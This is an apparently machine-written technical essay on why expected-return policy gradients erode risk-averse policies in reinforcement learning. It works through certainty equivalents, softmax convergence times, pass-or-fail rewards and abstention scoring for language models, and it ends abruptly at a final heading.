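# Why expected-return gradients penalize risk aversion and when they do not

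## Expected return, policy gradients and risk aversion

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by giving its actions numerical rewards and adjusting it so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. Most of these methods aim to raise the average reward. Risk aversion, a concept from economics, is a disposition to accept a lower average outcome in exchange for less uncertainty. Raising the average reward can conflict with risk aversion when the safer of two actions also has the lower average reward. Whether they conflict in a given task, and how strongly, depends on what the reward measures, how the learning rule uses it and which choices the task contains.

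### Policies, returns and the gradient

A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is usually a neural network whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. The total reward from one run of a task under a policy is the *return* G. Designers of long tasks often discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step ahead counts at 90% of its size and a reward two steps ahead at 81%.

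The return of a single run is partly a matter of chance. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the REINFORCE family of learning rules, names three places where chance enters: the situation that the environment presents, the action that the policy happens to pick, and the reward that follows that action in that situation. The *expected return* averages over all three:

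J(θ) = E[G]

A *mean-optimal policy* has the highest J available in the task. The *forgone return* of any policy is the J of a mean-optimal policy minus its own J, so it is zero for mean-optimal policies and positive for all others. Maximizing J is usually called risk-neutral reinforcement learning, and *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) introduces it under that name. It is risk-neutral because only the average return counts. As *R2L* (2025) points out, a policy can therefore score well on this objective and still be highly unreliable from one run to the next.

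The *expected-return gradient*, ∇J, is the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest. Computing it directly would require the probability of every possible run, which the training procedure does not know. A short piece of algebra gets around this. Write J as a sum over possible runs, each run's probability times its return. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient of J is the sum of each return times the gradient of that run's probability. The gradient of any probability equals the probability itself times the gradient of its logarithm. With that substitution the sum turns back into an average over runs, which the procedure can estimate by running the policy and watching what happens. The environment's own probabilities do not depend on θ and drop out of the gradient of the logarithm. What remains is the score-function form:

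∇J = E[G ∇log π]

The factor ∇log π, called the score, is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more likely. In a task with many steps, it is the sum of the scores of all the actions in the run. Each run pushes the parameters toward repeating what the policy just did, in proportion to the return, and the gradient is the average of these pushes. Actions with high returns get stronger pushes, and since the probabilities must sum to one, the other actions become less likely.

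Williams's rule makes one such push after every run, changing the parameters by η(G − b)∇log π, where η is a small step size and b is a baseline, often a running average of recent returns. He proved that the average of this update equals η∇J. The baseline does not change this average as long as it does not depend on the action just taken, because the score, ∇log π, averages to zero.

The formula has a consequence on which everything later rests. Grouping the runs of a one-step task by action gives

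∇J = Σ ∇π(a) · E[G | a],

where the sum runs over the actions a, and E[G | a] is the average return after action a. The spread of the returns, their worst case and their skew have all disappeared. Take a coin flip that pays $100 or $0, with the reward equal to the dollars won. Suppose the policy has a single parameter and takes the flip with probability p, where p follows the standard S-shaped logistic curve in that parameter. The score for taking the flip is then 1 − p. At p = 0.5 and with no baseline, heads moves the parameter by 50η and tails does not move it at all, for an average of 25η. Now replace the flip with a sure $50. Each such update is 25η exactly. On average the two are interchangeable.

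They differ in variance. The flip's updates are either 50η or zero, and the average emerges only over many runs. Williams's theorem shows that each update is an unbiased estimate of the right direction, but it doesn't guarantee where training ends. He describes a simple two-action rule, linear reward-inaction, whose expected movement is always toward the better action but which still has a nonzero chance of settling permanently on the worse one. He compares this to a random walk between two absorbing barriers, where some walks end at the left barrier despite a steady drift to the right.

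Many training runs, especially for language models, start from a fixed earlier policy, the *reference policy*, and maximize J minus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from it. This *KL penalty* grows as the current policy's action probabilities move away from those of the reference. For a single choice, the divergence is the sum over actions of π(a) · log(π(a)/π_ref(a)). If the reference takes the coin flip 10% of the time, the divergence is about 0.04 for a policy that takes it 20% of the time and about 0.51 for one that takes it half the time.

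### Certainty equivalents and the price of risk

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each amount of money. The decision-maker chooses the option with the highest expected utility. If u is a straight line, only the average amount matters and the decision-maker is risk-neutral. If u is *concave*, meaning that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, the decision-maker is risk-averse. Under expected utility theory, concavity and risk aversion are equivalent, as Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013) note in *Risk and choice*, their history of the subject. They trace the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed logarithmic utility in 1738 to explain why nobody pays more than a modest sum for a wager with an infinite average payoff.

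Modern measures of risk aversion date to a 1964 paper by John Pratt, reprinted as *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1992). The *certainty equivalent* (CE) of a gamble is the sure amount that the decision-maker values as much as the gamble. The *risk premium* is the gamble's average payoff minus its certainty equivalent. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes the premium as the most that someone would give up to remove the risk.

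The utility function used from here on has *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA):

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

Here w is wealth, and a larger α means more caution. For this function, the certainty equivalent of a gamble X is CE = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)]. In the coin flip for $100 or $0, with α at 0.01 per dollar, heads gives exp(−1) ≈ 0.368 and tails gives exp(0) = 1. Their average is 0.684, its logarithm is −0.380, and multiplying by −100 gives a certainty equivalent of about $38. The gamble's average payoff is $50, so the risk premium is about $12.

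*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), which is about making language models cautious, uses the same gamble and the same α as its running example. An agent with these preferences takes the flip over a sure $5 or even a sure $37, but declines it for a sure $39. A higher α means greater risk aversion. The flip's certainty equivalent is $48.75 at α = 0.001 and $6.93 at α = 0.1.

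Pratt also showed that the premium for a small gamble is approximately half the gamble's variance times −u″(w)/u′(w). In *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970) describe −u″(w)/u′(w) as Pratt's measure of local risk aversion. For CARA, it equals α at every level of wealth. The coin flip has a variance of 2,500, so the approximation gives 0.5 × 2,500 × 0.01, or $12.50, which is close to the exact $12.01 even though the gamble is not especially small.

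The "constant" in the name means that existing wealth makes no difference. Adding $1,000 to both outcomes of the flip raises its certainty equivalent by $1,000 and leaves the premium at $12. Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, the premium falls with wealth, from about $8.60 for someone with $100 to about $1.20 for someone with $1,000. CARA is convenient for scoring a system's choices because the scorer doesn't need to know what the system already owns or expects to receive.

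### Risk-averse over what?

Describing someone as "risk-averse" is incomplete without naming the quantity at risk. *Foundations of Risk Aversion* (2016) gives the example of a person who prefers an office at 40°F for certain to an even chance of 30°F or 60°F. The certain temperature is below the gamble's average of 45°F, but it is hard to say whether the choice shows risk aversion because the Fahrenheit scale is arbitrary here. Money has a more natural scale, which is why Pratt could use it without much argument.

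For a system in training, risk aversion can be defined on at least two scales, which people confuse. One is the training return itself. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (Nass, Belousov and Peters, 2019) presents a learner that is deliberately risk-averse on this scale. Instead of E[G], it maximizes −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γG)], where γ is a caution setting and not a discount factor. This is the CARA certainty equivalent with the return in place of wealth, so at γ = 0.01 the learner would value the coin flip at $38. The spread of returns affects the average update because the formula replaces each return with an exponential transform that weights bad runs heavily. As γ approaches zero, the objective approaches the plain average used in ordinary training.

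The other scale is some quantity in the world, such as money, that may or may not move with the reward. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to make AI systems cautious about money and computing power, separates caution over real resources from caution over "points", a score that the developers control. In a separate argument about usefulness, Forethought holds that the right payment scheme can lead an agent that is cautious about its own resources to act risk-neutrally with someone else's wealth. Hedge funds do something similar when they pay traders, most of whom are risk-averse about their own wealth, in a way that makes their trades with the fund's money closer to risk-neutral. In the coin-flip task above, reward and dollars were the same number, so caution about one was caution about the other. A developer could instead grade answers to questions about hypothetical money,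 or pay a model according to a rule tied to its reward. In those arrangements, a choice that is cautious about dollars need not be cautious about return or have a lower expected return.

A *risk-averse policy*, as the term is used here, chooses as if it were maximizing the expectation of a concave utility function. The term describes only the policy's choices and leaves open the reasons for them. A network that takes a sure $39 over the flip may have something like a dislike of risk, but it may also be copying cautious examples from its training text or following an instruction in its prompt. It may even be risk-neutral and wrong about the coin. If it puts the chance of heads at 35%, it values the flip at $35 and takes the $39 because that has the higher expected value. Forethought makes a related point that differences in utility establish facts about preferences between gambles but not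 about, for instance, how hard an agent will work for its next dollar. The score-function gradient raises or lowers the probabilities of actions, and it changes whatever attitude lies behind them only insofar as the same parameters produce both.

### The case for a pressure toward risk neutrality

Published examples show that risk aversion over return can lower expected return. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) gives a small example with a discount factor of 0.9. At each step, a system can take a safe action with no reward, or a risky action with a reward of 1 and a 1% chance of falling into a trap. The trap gives a reward of −10 at every step from then on, for a discounted total of −100. The mean-optimal policy always takes the risky action and has an expected return of about 0.917. Under an exponential utility with a risk parameter of 0.1, the value of the risky action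 falls to about −47.59, compared with 0 for the safe one, so the risk-averse policy always plays safe and forgoes the entire 0.917.

Nass and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulated investment problem with 30 assets, where the assets with higher average returns also had more variable returns. Raising the risk-aversion parameter narrowed the distribution of returns and lowered its mean.

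The loss in expected return from risk aversion can also be small. In an eight-stage assignment problem with jobs of random value, *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) reports an average reward of 2.449 for the risk-neutral policy and 2.432 for the risk-averse one, with standard deviations of 0.608 and 0.585. The loss is about 0.7%. Over the 10,000 test episodes, that is roughly two standard errors if the episodes for the two policies were independent, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

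Ordinary training can work against risk aversion because cautious choices sometimes have a lower average return than the alternatives. Training along the expected-return gradient shifts probability toward actions with higher average returns, and therefore away from those cautious choices.

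## A sure $40 or a coin flip for $100

The smallest task in which training works against caution has one step and two options. The policy can take a sure $40 or a coin flip that pays $100 or $0. The reward equals the dollars won, so caution about money is also caution about return. Dhoot and colleagues include this choice in some of the written character descriptions they train models to follow, though their training does not use dollars won as the reward.

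The cautious policy has CARA utility with α = 0.01 per dollar. Under this utility, the flip is worth the same as a sure payment of about $38, so the policy takes the $40. The mean-optimal policy takes the flip, which averages $50, so the cautious policy gives up $10 in expected return.

### What the cautious choice costs

An agent that takes the sure $40 gives up $10 of expected return, because the flip is worth $50 on average. This forgone return depends on the offer and differs from the flip's risk premium, which is $12.01. The agent would be indifferent between the flip and a sure $37.99. The offer of $40 is $2.01 more than that, so the forgone return is $2.01 less than the premium.

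| Sure sum offered | Cautious policy takes | Its expected return | Forgone return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | the flip | $50 | $0 |
| $37.99 | either | $50 or $37.99 | $0 or $12.01 |
| $39 | the sure sum | $39 | $11 |
| $40 | the sure sum | $40 | $10 |
| $49 | the sure sum | $49 | $1 |
| $55 | the sure sum | $55 | $0 |

The forgone return is zero for low offers, jumps at $37.99, and then falls dollar for dollar until the sure sum reaches $50. Above $50, the cautious and mean-optimal policies agree. The forgone return equals the premium only at the point of indifference, and only if the policy breaks the tie by taking the sure sum. Its average across a range of offers is much lower. If the task drew the sure sum uniformly from $0 to $100, the cautious policy would average $61.78 per choice and the mean-optimal policy $62.50, a difference of 72 cents.

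A policy can also have a large risk premium without giving up any expected return. The character descriptions of Dhoot and colleagues balance the $40 example with one in which the agent takes a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. That gamble averages $450 and has a certainty equivalent of about $138, so its premium is about $312. The mean-optimal policy takes the same gamble, so both policies have the same expected return here.

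### A bound on the forgone return

The pattern holds for any pair of options. Call the chosen option A and the rejected one B. The average of each is its certainty equivalent plus its premium, and subtracting one from the other gives

E[B] − E[A] = [premium(B) − premium(A)] − [CE(A) − CE(B)].

An agent that maximizes expected utility chooses A only if CE(A) is at least as large as CE(B). The second bracket therefore cannot be negative, and

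E[B] − E[A] ≤ premium(B) − premium(A),

with equality only when the agent is indifferent. Nothing in the proof depends on CARA. It works for any utility function that rises with money, and A and B can be whole policies, with the returns of long runs in place of single payoffs.

When A is a sure sum, it has no premium, so the limit on the forgone return is B's premium. When both options are risky, the limit is tighter because A's premium is subtracted from B's. Suppose the alternative to the $100 flip is a milder flip for $70 or $20. It averages $45 and has a certainty equivalent of $41.91, so the cautious policy chooses it. The premium is $12.01 for the $100 flip and $3.09 for the milder one, so the forgone return can be at most $8.92. It is actually $5. If A has the larger premium, the limit is negative and A must have the higher average, as with the $600 gamble.

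At high stakes the bound can be nearly exact. One evaluation question that Dhoot and colleagues reproduce offers two gambles:

- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000

The answer key lists the first gamble as the right choice for a CARA agent with α = 0.01. At that setting, the possible $70,000 loss largely determines the choice, so the agent in effect compares a 14% chance of that loss with a 22% chance. The certainty equivalents are about −$69,803 and −$69,849, only $45 apart, while the averages are $14,280 and $678,800. If reward in a training task equaled these dollar amounts, a policy that followed the key would give up $664,520 in average reward. The agent still prefers the first gamble because the second has a risk premium $664,565 higher, which exceeds the difference in averages by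 $45.

### Where the gradient points

The same accounting applies to a policy as its parameters change. Let CE(θ) be the certainty equivalent of the policy's return, counting the randomness of its own choices along with that of the environment. Then

J(θ) = CE(θ) + premium(θ), and so ∇J = ∇CE + ∇premium.

Suppose that a developer has trained a policy to maximize CE, for instance with the risk-averse objective of Nass and colleagues, and that it has reached a smooth maximum away from any boundary. At such a point ∇CE is zero, which leaves

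∇J = ∇premium.

If the developer now switches to ordinary training, the first step goes in the direction that raises the premium fastest. This is exactly the pressure toward risk neutrality, and it disappears only where the premium is also flat to first order.

The identity applies to an investment in which the policy chooses the number of units, x. Each unit returns $1 on average, with a standard deviation of $10, and outcomes are normally distributed. The average return is x dollars. For a normal distribution, the CARA premium is exactly α/2 times the variance, so here the premium is x²/2. The certainty equivalent, x − x²/2, is highest at one unit, where the average and the premium both rise at a rate of $1 per unit.

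The expected-return gradient contains only averages, so the rise in the premium does not mean that the training rule rewards risk itself. A small step from the maximum of the certainty equivalent raises the average but barely changes the certainty equivalent, so the premium rises. Larger steps also lower the certainty equivalent. Moving from a sure $40 to the flip raises J by $10, which is a $12.01 increase in the premium minus a $2.01 decrease in the certainty equivalent.

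The maximum must be interior, and in the choice between $40 and the flip it is not. Let p be the policy's probability of taking the $40. Its certainty equivalent rises until p = 1, so the maximum lies at the boundary and ∇CE does not vanish there with respect to p. Near p = 1, each unit of p adds about $2.03 of certainty equivalent and removes about $12.03 of premium, so J falls by $10. The pressure on this policy is therefore weaker than it would be if only the premium counted, for the same reason that the forgone return is smaller than the premium.

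### How quickly training removes the caution

Policies usually express p through a logistic or softmax curve, which never quite reaches 1. As *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out, a softmax policy attains a deterministic optimum only as its parameters go to infinity. Let θ now be the log-odds of the sure $40, so that p is the logistic function of θ and dp/dθ = p(1−p). Since J = 40p + 50(1−p) = 50 − 10p, the gradient is

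dJ/dθ = −10p(1−p).

The gradient is always negative, so training lowers p. Its magnitude is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 2.5. It falls to 0.9 at p = 0.9, about 0.1 at p = 0.99 and about 0.01 at p = 0.999.

To turn these slopes into times, let θ follow the gradient continuously. One unit of time corresponds to updates whose step sizes add up to 1, such as 100 updates with a step size of 0.01. Then dp/dt = −10p²(1−p)². The square appears because the same factor enters twice, once in the size of the gradient and once in how far a given change in θ moves p. Integrating from a starting value p down to one half gives

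t = (1/10) · [1/(1−p) − 1/p + 2 ln(p/(1−p))].

The time is about 1.3 units from p = 0.9, 10.8 from p = 0.99 and 101 from p = 0.999. For very cautious policies the first term dominates, and the time is roughly 1/(10(1 − p)), where 1 − p is the probability of taking the flip.

The policy's behavior changes little for most of that time. At the start, p = 0.999, so the policy takes the flip 0.1% of the time. After half of the 101 units, it takes the flip about 0.2% of the time. After 90 units, it still takes the $40 about 99% of the time. The probability of taking the $40 falls from 90% to 50% in only the last 1.3 units. A developer who checked the policy's behavior during the first 90 units could easily conclude that training had not changed its caution.

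The 10 in these formulas is the forgone return. If the sure amount is $49 instead of $40, the flip's premium is still $12.01, but the forgone return is $1 and every time is ten times longer. The time needed to learn caution depends instead on the margin in certainty equivalent (CE). In the $40 task that margin is only about $2, so a learner that followed the gradient of CE would need about 53 units to raise p from 0.5 to 0.99. Expected-return training reverses that change in 10.8 units. At $49 the CE margin is about $11 and the forgone return is $1, so the learner would acquire caution much faster than expected-return training would remove it.

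### Why a nearly deterministic policy gets so little correction

With a baseline equal to J, the average update is the sum of −10p(1−p)² from runs that take the $40 and −10p²(1−p) from runs that take the flip. At p = 0.99, therefore, 99% of the update comes from the 1% of runs that take the flip. The other runs return $40, only $0.10 below the policy's average of $40.10, so they contribute very little.

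Sampling makes matters worse. At p = 0.999, a batch of 500 runs contains no flip about 61% of the time. Every return in such a batch is $40, so if the learning rule uses the batch average as its baseline, the update is exactly zero. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) notes that, for policy gradients in general, an estimate of zero may be close to the gradient's true size and still give no information about its direction. When the policy does try the flip, heads lowers θ by about 60 times the step size, while tails raises it by about 40 times the step size and so makes the policy more cautious.

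The calculation matches published work on softmax policies. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives each action its own parameter, called a logit. The gradient for an action's logit is the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward, J. For the sure $40 the gradient is p × (40 − J) = −10p(1−p), and for the flip it is 10p(1−p). Since both logits move, the log-odds change twice as fast as with the single parameter θ, and the times halve. On the paper's scale, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, p takes roughly 170, 1,350 and 12,700 exact updates to fall to one half.

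Mei and colleagues also prove that the length of the gradient is at least the probability of the best action times the shortfall in expected reward. In this task that lower bound is (1−p) × 10p, and the two-logit gradient exceeds it by a factor of √2. The dependence on the best action's probability is unavoidable, because in their three-action example the shortfall stays above one half while the gradient shrinks to zero along with that probability. In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues measured how long plain gradient ascent takes to escape a bad starting policy, and found that the time grows in inverse proportion to the best action's initial probability. They also prove a lower bound on this time of the form C/(Δ · π(best action)), where Δ is the gap in reward between the best and second-best actions. The leading term of the formula above, 1/(10(1−p)),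 has this form.

Saturation delays the shift from the sure $40 to the coin flip but does not prevent it. Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, softmax training in a one-step task converges to the policy with the highest mean return from any starting point. The shortfall in mean return eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

The learning rule also matters. Mei and colleagues note that dropping the probability factor from the softmax gradient gives mirror descent. This method multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its reward and then rescales, so in this task the log-odds of choosing the $40 fall by 10 per unit of time, however cautious the policy is.

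| Starting p | One parameter | Two logits | Mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 0.46 |
| 0.999 | 101 | 51 | 0.69 |

All three rules have the same objective, and the forgone return is the same $10. Yet starting from p = 0.999, the time for p to reach one half differs across the rules by a factor of almost 150. These figures assume exact averages. If a mirror-descent learner estimated rewards from its own runs, it would still have no data on the flip until the policy sampled it.

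A third option can make the plain softmax rule reinforce caution for a while. If that option is worth nothing, and the policy takes the $40 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the policy's average is $39.70. The $40 is 30 cents above that average, so its logit rises at 0.98 × 0.30, or about 0.29. The flip is $10.30 above average, but at 1% probability its logit rises at only 0.10, so training at first makes the flip rarer. Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. It happens because the worthless option pulls the average below $40. Close to the corner, the flip gains on the $40 only once it is at least twice as likely as the worthless option. With only the original two options, this cannot happen, because the $40 is always below the policy's average.

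Mei and colleagues give an example in which the policy stays stuck for a long time. The three rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts by choosing them with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Training first moves the policy toward the 0.9 option, and it takes more than 7,000 updates to leave it. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. Mei and Osband analyze a rule from Osband's earlier work that weights each term of the gradient by a function of how good and how unexpected the action was, so that rare bad actions count for little. With this rule, the policy escapes much faster from the original starting probabilities.

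Language models show a related effect. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a model-dependent factor times σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers. If all the answers the model is likely to give earn about the same reward, the prompt contributes almost nothing to the gradient, however poor that reward is. They doubt that near-deterministic outputs are a common cause, since language models seldom put nearly all their probability on one output. But a model can vary its wording freely and still end every answer by taking the $40. Those answers all earn the same reward, so the prompt still contributes almost nothing.

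In experiments with two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, Razin and colleagues found many such prompts in three of seven text-generation datasets, and reinforcement learning did little to improve the rewards on them. The Adam optimizer did not help, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch and leaves each prompt's relative contribution unchanged. A short round of supervised training before reinforcement learning did help. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward that it reached after supervised training on all of them. By analogy, a few demonstrations of taking the flip might make a cautious model's choices less deterministic, so that reinforcement learning could change them.

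Training for caution may produce that near-determinism. In a one-dimensional test problem, Nass and colleagues found that risk-averse updates always reduced the variance of the policy's exploration, because a policy's random choices add to the spread of its returns. They warn that such a learner may settle on a policy too early. If that policy is nearly deterministic, ordinary training would be slowest to correct it.

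All these times are calculated as if θ affected only one choice. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so training on other gambles that it still accepts half the time could also change how often it takes the sure $40, even though the $40 choice itself adds almost nothing to the gradient.

### Many choices in a row

In a longer task, an early choice affects which choices come later. Kakade and Langford supply the accounting for this in a result now known as the performance difference lemma. Write V(s) for the expected return of the mean-optimal policy from situation s onward, and Q(s, a) for the expected return of taking action a in s and then following the mean-optimal policy. The loss from an action is V(s) − Q(s, a), which is never negative. Applied to a cautious policy, the lemma becomes

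forgone return = E[ Σ γᵗ (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)) ],

where γ is the discount factor and the average runs over the situations and actions that occur under the cautious policy. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) writes out the proof for ordinary discounted returns. On average, each Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted V of the next situation. When the terms are added up, every V after the first cancels. What remains is the mean-optimal policy's expected return from the start minus the rewards that the cautious policy collects.

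The losses therefore add up only over the situations that the cautious policy visits. In the trap example from the previous section, where a risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of ending in a trap, the cautious policy stays at the starting point forever. Each safe action delays a prospect worth 0.917 by one step, which loses 0.0917 at a discount factor of 0.9. The discounted sum of these losses over all steps is the full 0.917. This sum includes nothing from the trap, since the cautious policy never falls into it.

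A two-round task shows how the sum works. In round one, the policy chooses between the sure $40 and the coin flip for $100. If it takes the $40, round two offers a sure $49 or another flip for $100. If it flips, round two offers a sure $39 or another flip for $100, whatever the result of the first flip. Rewards are not discounted. The cautious CARA policy takes $40 and then $49, for a total of $89, while the mean-optimal policy flips twice and averages $100. The $11 difference is the $10 the cautious policy loses on average in round one plus the $1 it loses in round two. Taking the $39 would also lose $11 on average, but the cautious policy never gets that offer, so the sum excludes that loss.

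The gradient also weights situations by how often the current policy visits them. Mei and colleagues show that, for a softmax policy, the gradient for an action in a given situation is proportional to this frequency times the action's probability times its advantage. The advantage assumes that the current policy, with its caution, makes the later choices. In the two-round task, flipping in round one and then behaving cautiously averages 50 + 39 = $89, the same as the cautious policy already gets. If the policy is almost certain to be cautious, the gradient on its first choice is therefore close to zero, although by the lemma that choice accounts for $10 of the $11. The gradient at the $39 offer is also close to zero, because that offer rarely comes up. Nearly all of the initial gradient falls on the $49 choice, which accounts for the other $1.

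Once the policy has learned to flip instead of taking the $49, the $40 route is worth $90, while the other route is still worth about $89. Training then favors taking the $40 in round one until the policy flips at least one time in eleven when offered $39, which it seldom gets the chance to learn. Kakade and Langford describe the same kind of interference in a task with two situations. The policy starts out spending 20% of its time in the second situation. As it learns to collect reward in the first, that share falls as low as one in ten million, and the average reward stays flat for a very long time.

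A policy gets no gradient from a situation it never reaches during training. Mei and colleagues construct a task in which training leaves out some situations and settles on a policy that acts suboptimally in them. Caution in such a situation doesn't lower the policy's return during training, so training doesn't change it unless shared parameters carry over what the policy learned elsewhere. If a later task includes that situation, the policy may still take the sure sum there.

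## Tasks graded only pass or fail

In the choice between $40 and the coin flip, training penalized caution because the sure $40 lay between the gamble's two outcomes. Many training tasks have no intermediate outcome. For example, a program either passes its tests, for a return of 1, or fails them, for a return of 0. Every policy is then a gamble over the same two outcomes, and policies differ only in their probability p of passing.

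### Why risk attitudes make no difference

For any utility function u over this return,

E[u] = (1 − p)·u(0) + p·u(1) = u(0) + p(u(1) − u(0)).

If u rises with the return, the difference u(1) − u(0) is a positive number that does not depend on the policy. Every increasing utility function therefore ranks policies by p, whether it is concave, straight or convex. The expected return J is p itself, so

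∇E[u] = (u(1) − u(0)) ∇J.

The gradients of expected utility and expected return point in the same direction at every setting of the parameters and differ only by a constant multiplier. Under CARA utility with α = 1 per point, the multiplier is 1 − exp(−1), or about 0.632. A learner that maximized this utility would follow the same path as an ordinary learner at 63% of the speed. The same holds for any two returns a < b, with (u(b) − u(a))/(b − a) as the multiplier.

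A risk premium still exists on pass-or-fail tasks. When the probability of passing, p, is 0.5, the return is the same coin flip as before, with one point in place of $100. But the variance of the return is p(1−p), so a policy cannot reduce the spread without also changing the average. A cautious agent has no safer option with a lower average to choose, so it forgoes no return.

### Code and mathematics checked by machine

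Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines the basic reward as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning before it. *Physics-R1* (2026) recommends this reward over a graded one with five components because the graded version rewarded LaTeX formatting that a model could produce without solving the physics problem.

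A common learning rule for such tasks, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Replacing the rewards 1 and 0 with their CARA utilities, 0.632 and 0, does not change these weights, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the divisor. So when rewards take only two values, GRPO also removes the difference in learning speed between training on rewards and training on utilities.

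Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular training algorithms with binary rewards perform gradient ascent on an increasing function of p, the probability of a correct answer. For REINFORCE the function is p itself, and for GRPO it is close to the arcsine of √p. With a single question, maximizing any of these functions is equivalent to maximizing p.

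The point matters to a developer who teaches a model caution about money and then continues with ordinary training in mathematics or programming. In their proposal for Forethought, Thornley and MacAskill warn that capability training could reward risk attitudes that clash with the ones the developer wants. They also describe a payment scheme that ties a model's pay to its reward, and they note the two-value result as a limitation. If return has only two values, "there are no risks to balance", and any agent maximizes its chance of the higher payment, so such tasks neither penalize risk aversion nor teach it.

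Thornley and MacAskill add that most verifiable-reward setups are not binary, because they include length penalties, format rewards, rewards for intermediate steps and other adjustments. For one of its tasks, *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and correct formatting a weight of 0.1, so the return can be 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1. Thornley and MacAskill also expect more training tasks to reward degrees of success, such as how efficient a program is.

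Their example of a choice that becomes risky is between a short response and a longer one that is more likely to succeed but incurs a length penalty. Suppose the short response succeeds 60% of the time and the long one loses 0.1 points whether or not it succeeds. A risk-neutral policy writes the long response if it succeeds more than 70% of the time. A CARA policy with α = 1 writes it if it succeeds more than 69.3% of the time, because success is less variable at the higher rate. With α = 3 the threshold is 71.7%, because the worst outcome of the long response is −0.1 instead of 0, and a very cautious agent gives that outcome more weight. So the penalty restores some pressure, but the pressure is weak here, and even its direction depends on the degree of caution. The α = 1 policy gives up at most about 0.007 points.

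### Adding an option to decline

Under the usual binary scoring, a model that answers "I don't know" earns 0, the same as for a wrong answer. Guessing is therefore never worse than abstaining, as Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) observe in *Honesty over Accuracy*. This holds for any increasing utility function, because declining has no chance of passing. A developer can make abstaining the safer choice without adding a third score. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 only for a wrong answer. After training on this reward, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In both schemes, the treatment of declining depends on what counts as a pass, not on risk aversion over the return.

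A third value changes this. Let a correct answer earn +1, a wrong one −λ and declining 0, and let q be the probability that the model's answer is correct. Answering has an expected return of q − λ(1−q), so a risk-neutral policy answers when

q > λ/(1+λ),

which is the threshold that Mohamadi and colleagues give. A CARA policy compares expected utilities instead and answers when

q > (exp(αλ) − 1)/(exp(αλ) − exp(−α)).

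With λ = 1 and α = 1, the risk-neutral policy starts to answer at q = 0.5 and the cautious one at q = 0.73. Both decline below 0.5 and both answer above 0.73, so expected-return training penalizes caution only on the questions in between. At q = 0.7, for instance, answering averages 0.4 points, so training pushes the cautious policy to answer where it would decline. Near q = 0.73, declining forgoes 0.46 points on average, which is the full risk premium of an answer.

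The thresholds depend heavily on the scores. If a correct answer scores c instead of 1, the thresholds become λ/(c+λ) and (exp(αλ) − 1)/(exp(αλ) − exp(−αc)).

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Risk-neutral policy answers above | Cautious policy (α = 1) answers above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | 50% | 73% |
| 1 | −4 | 80% | 98.8% |
| 1 | −8 | 88.9% | 99.98% |
| 4 | −1 | 20% | 63.6% |
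| 8 | −1 | 11.1% | 63.2% |
| 0 | −1 | 100% | 100% |

In the top and bottom rows, the return again has only two values, because declining earns the same as a wrong answer in one and the same as a correct answer in the other. Within each of these rows, the thresholds are equal.

These thresholds refer to the true chance of being right, which training responds to. A model that is right 45% of the time when its confidence is 60% gets more reward on average by declining at λ = 1, even if it is risk-neutral.

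### Models that answer, refuse or guess

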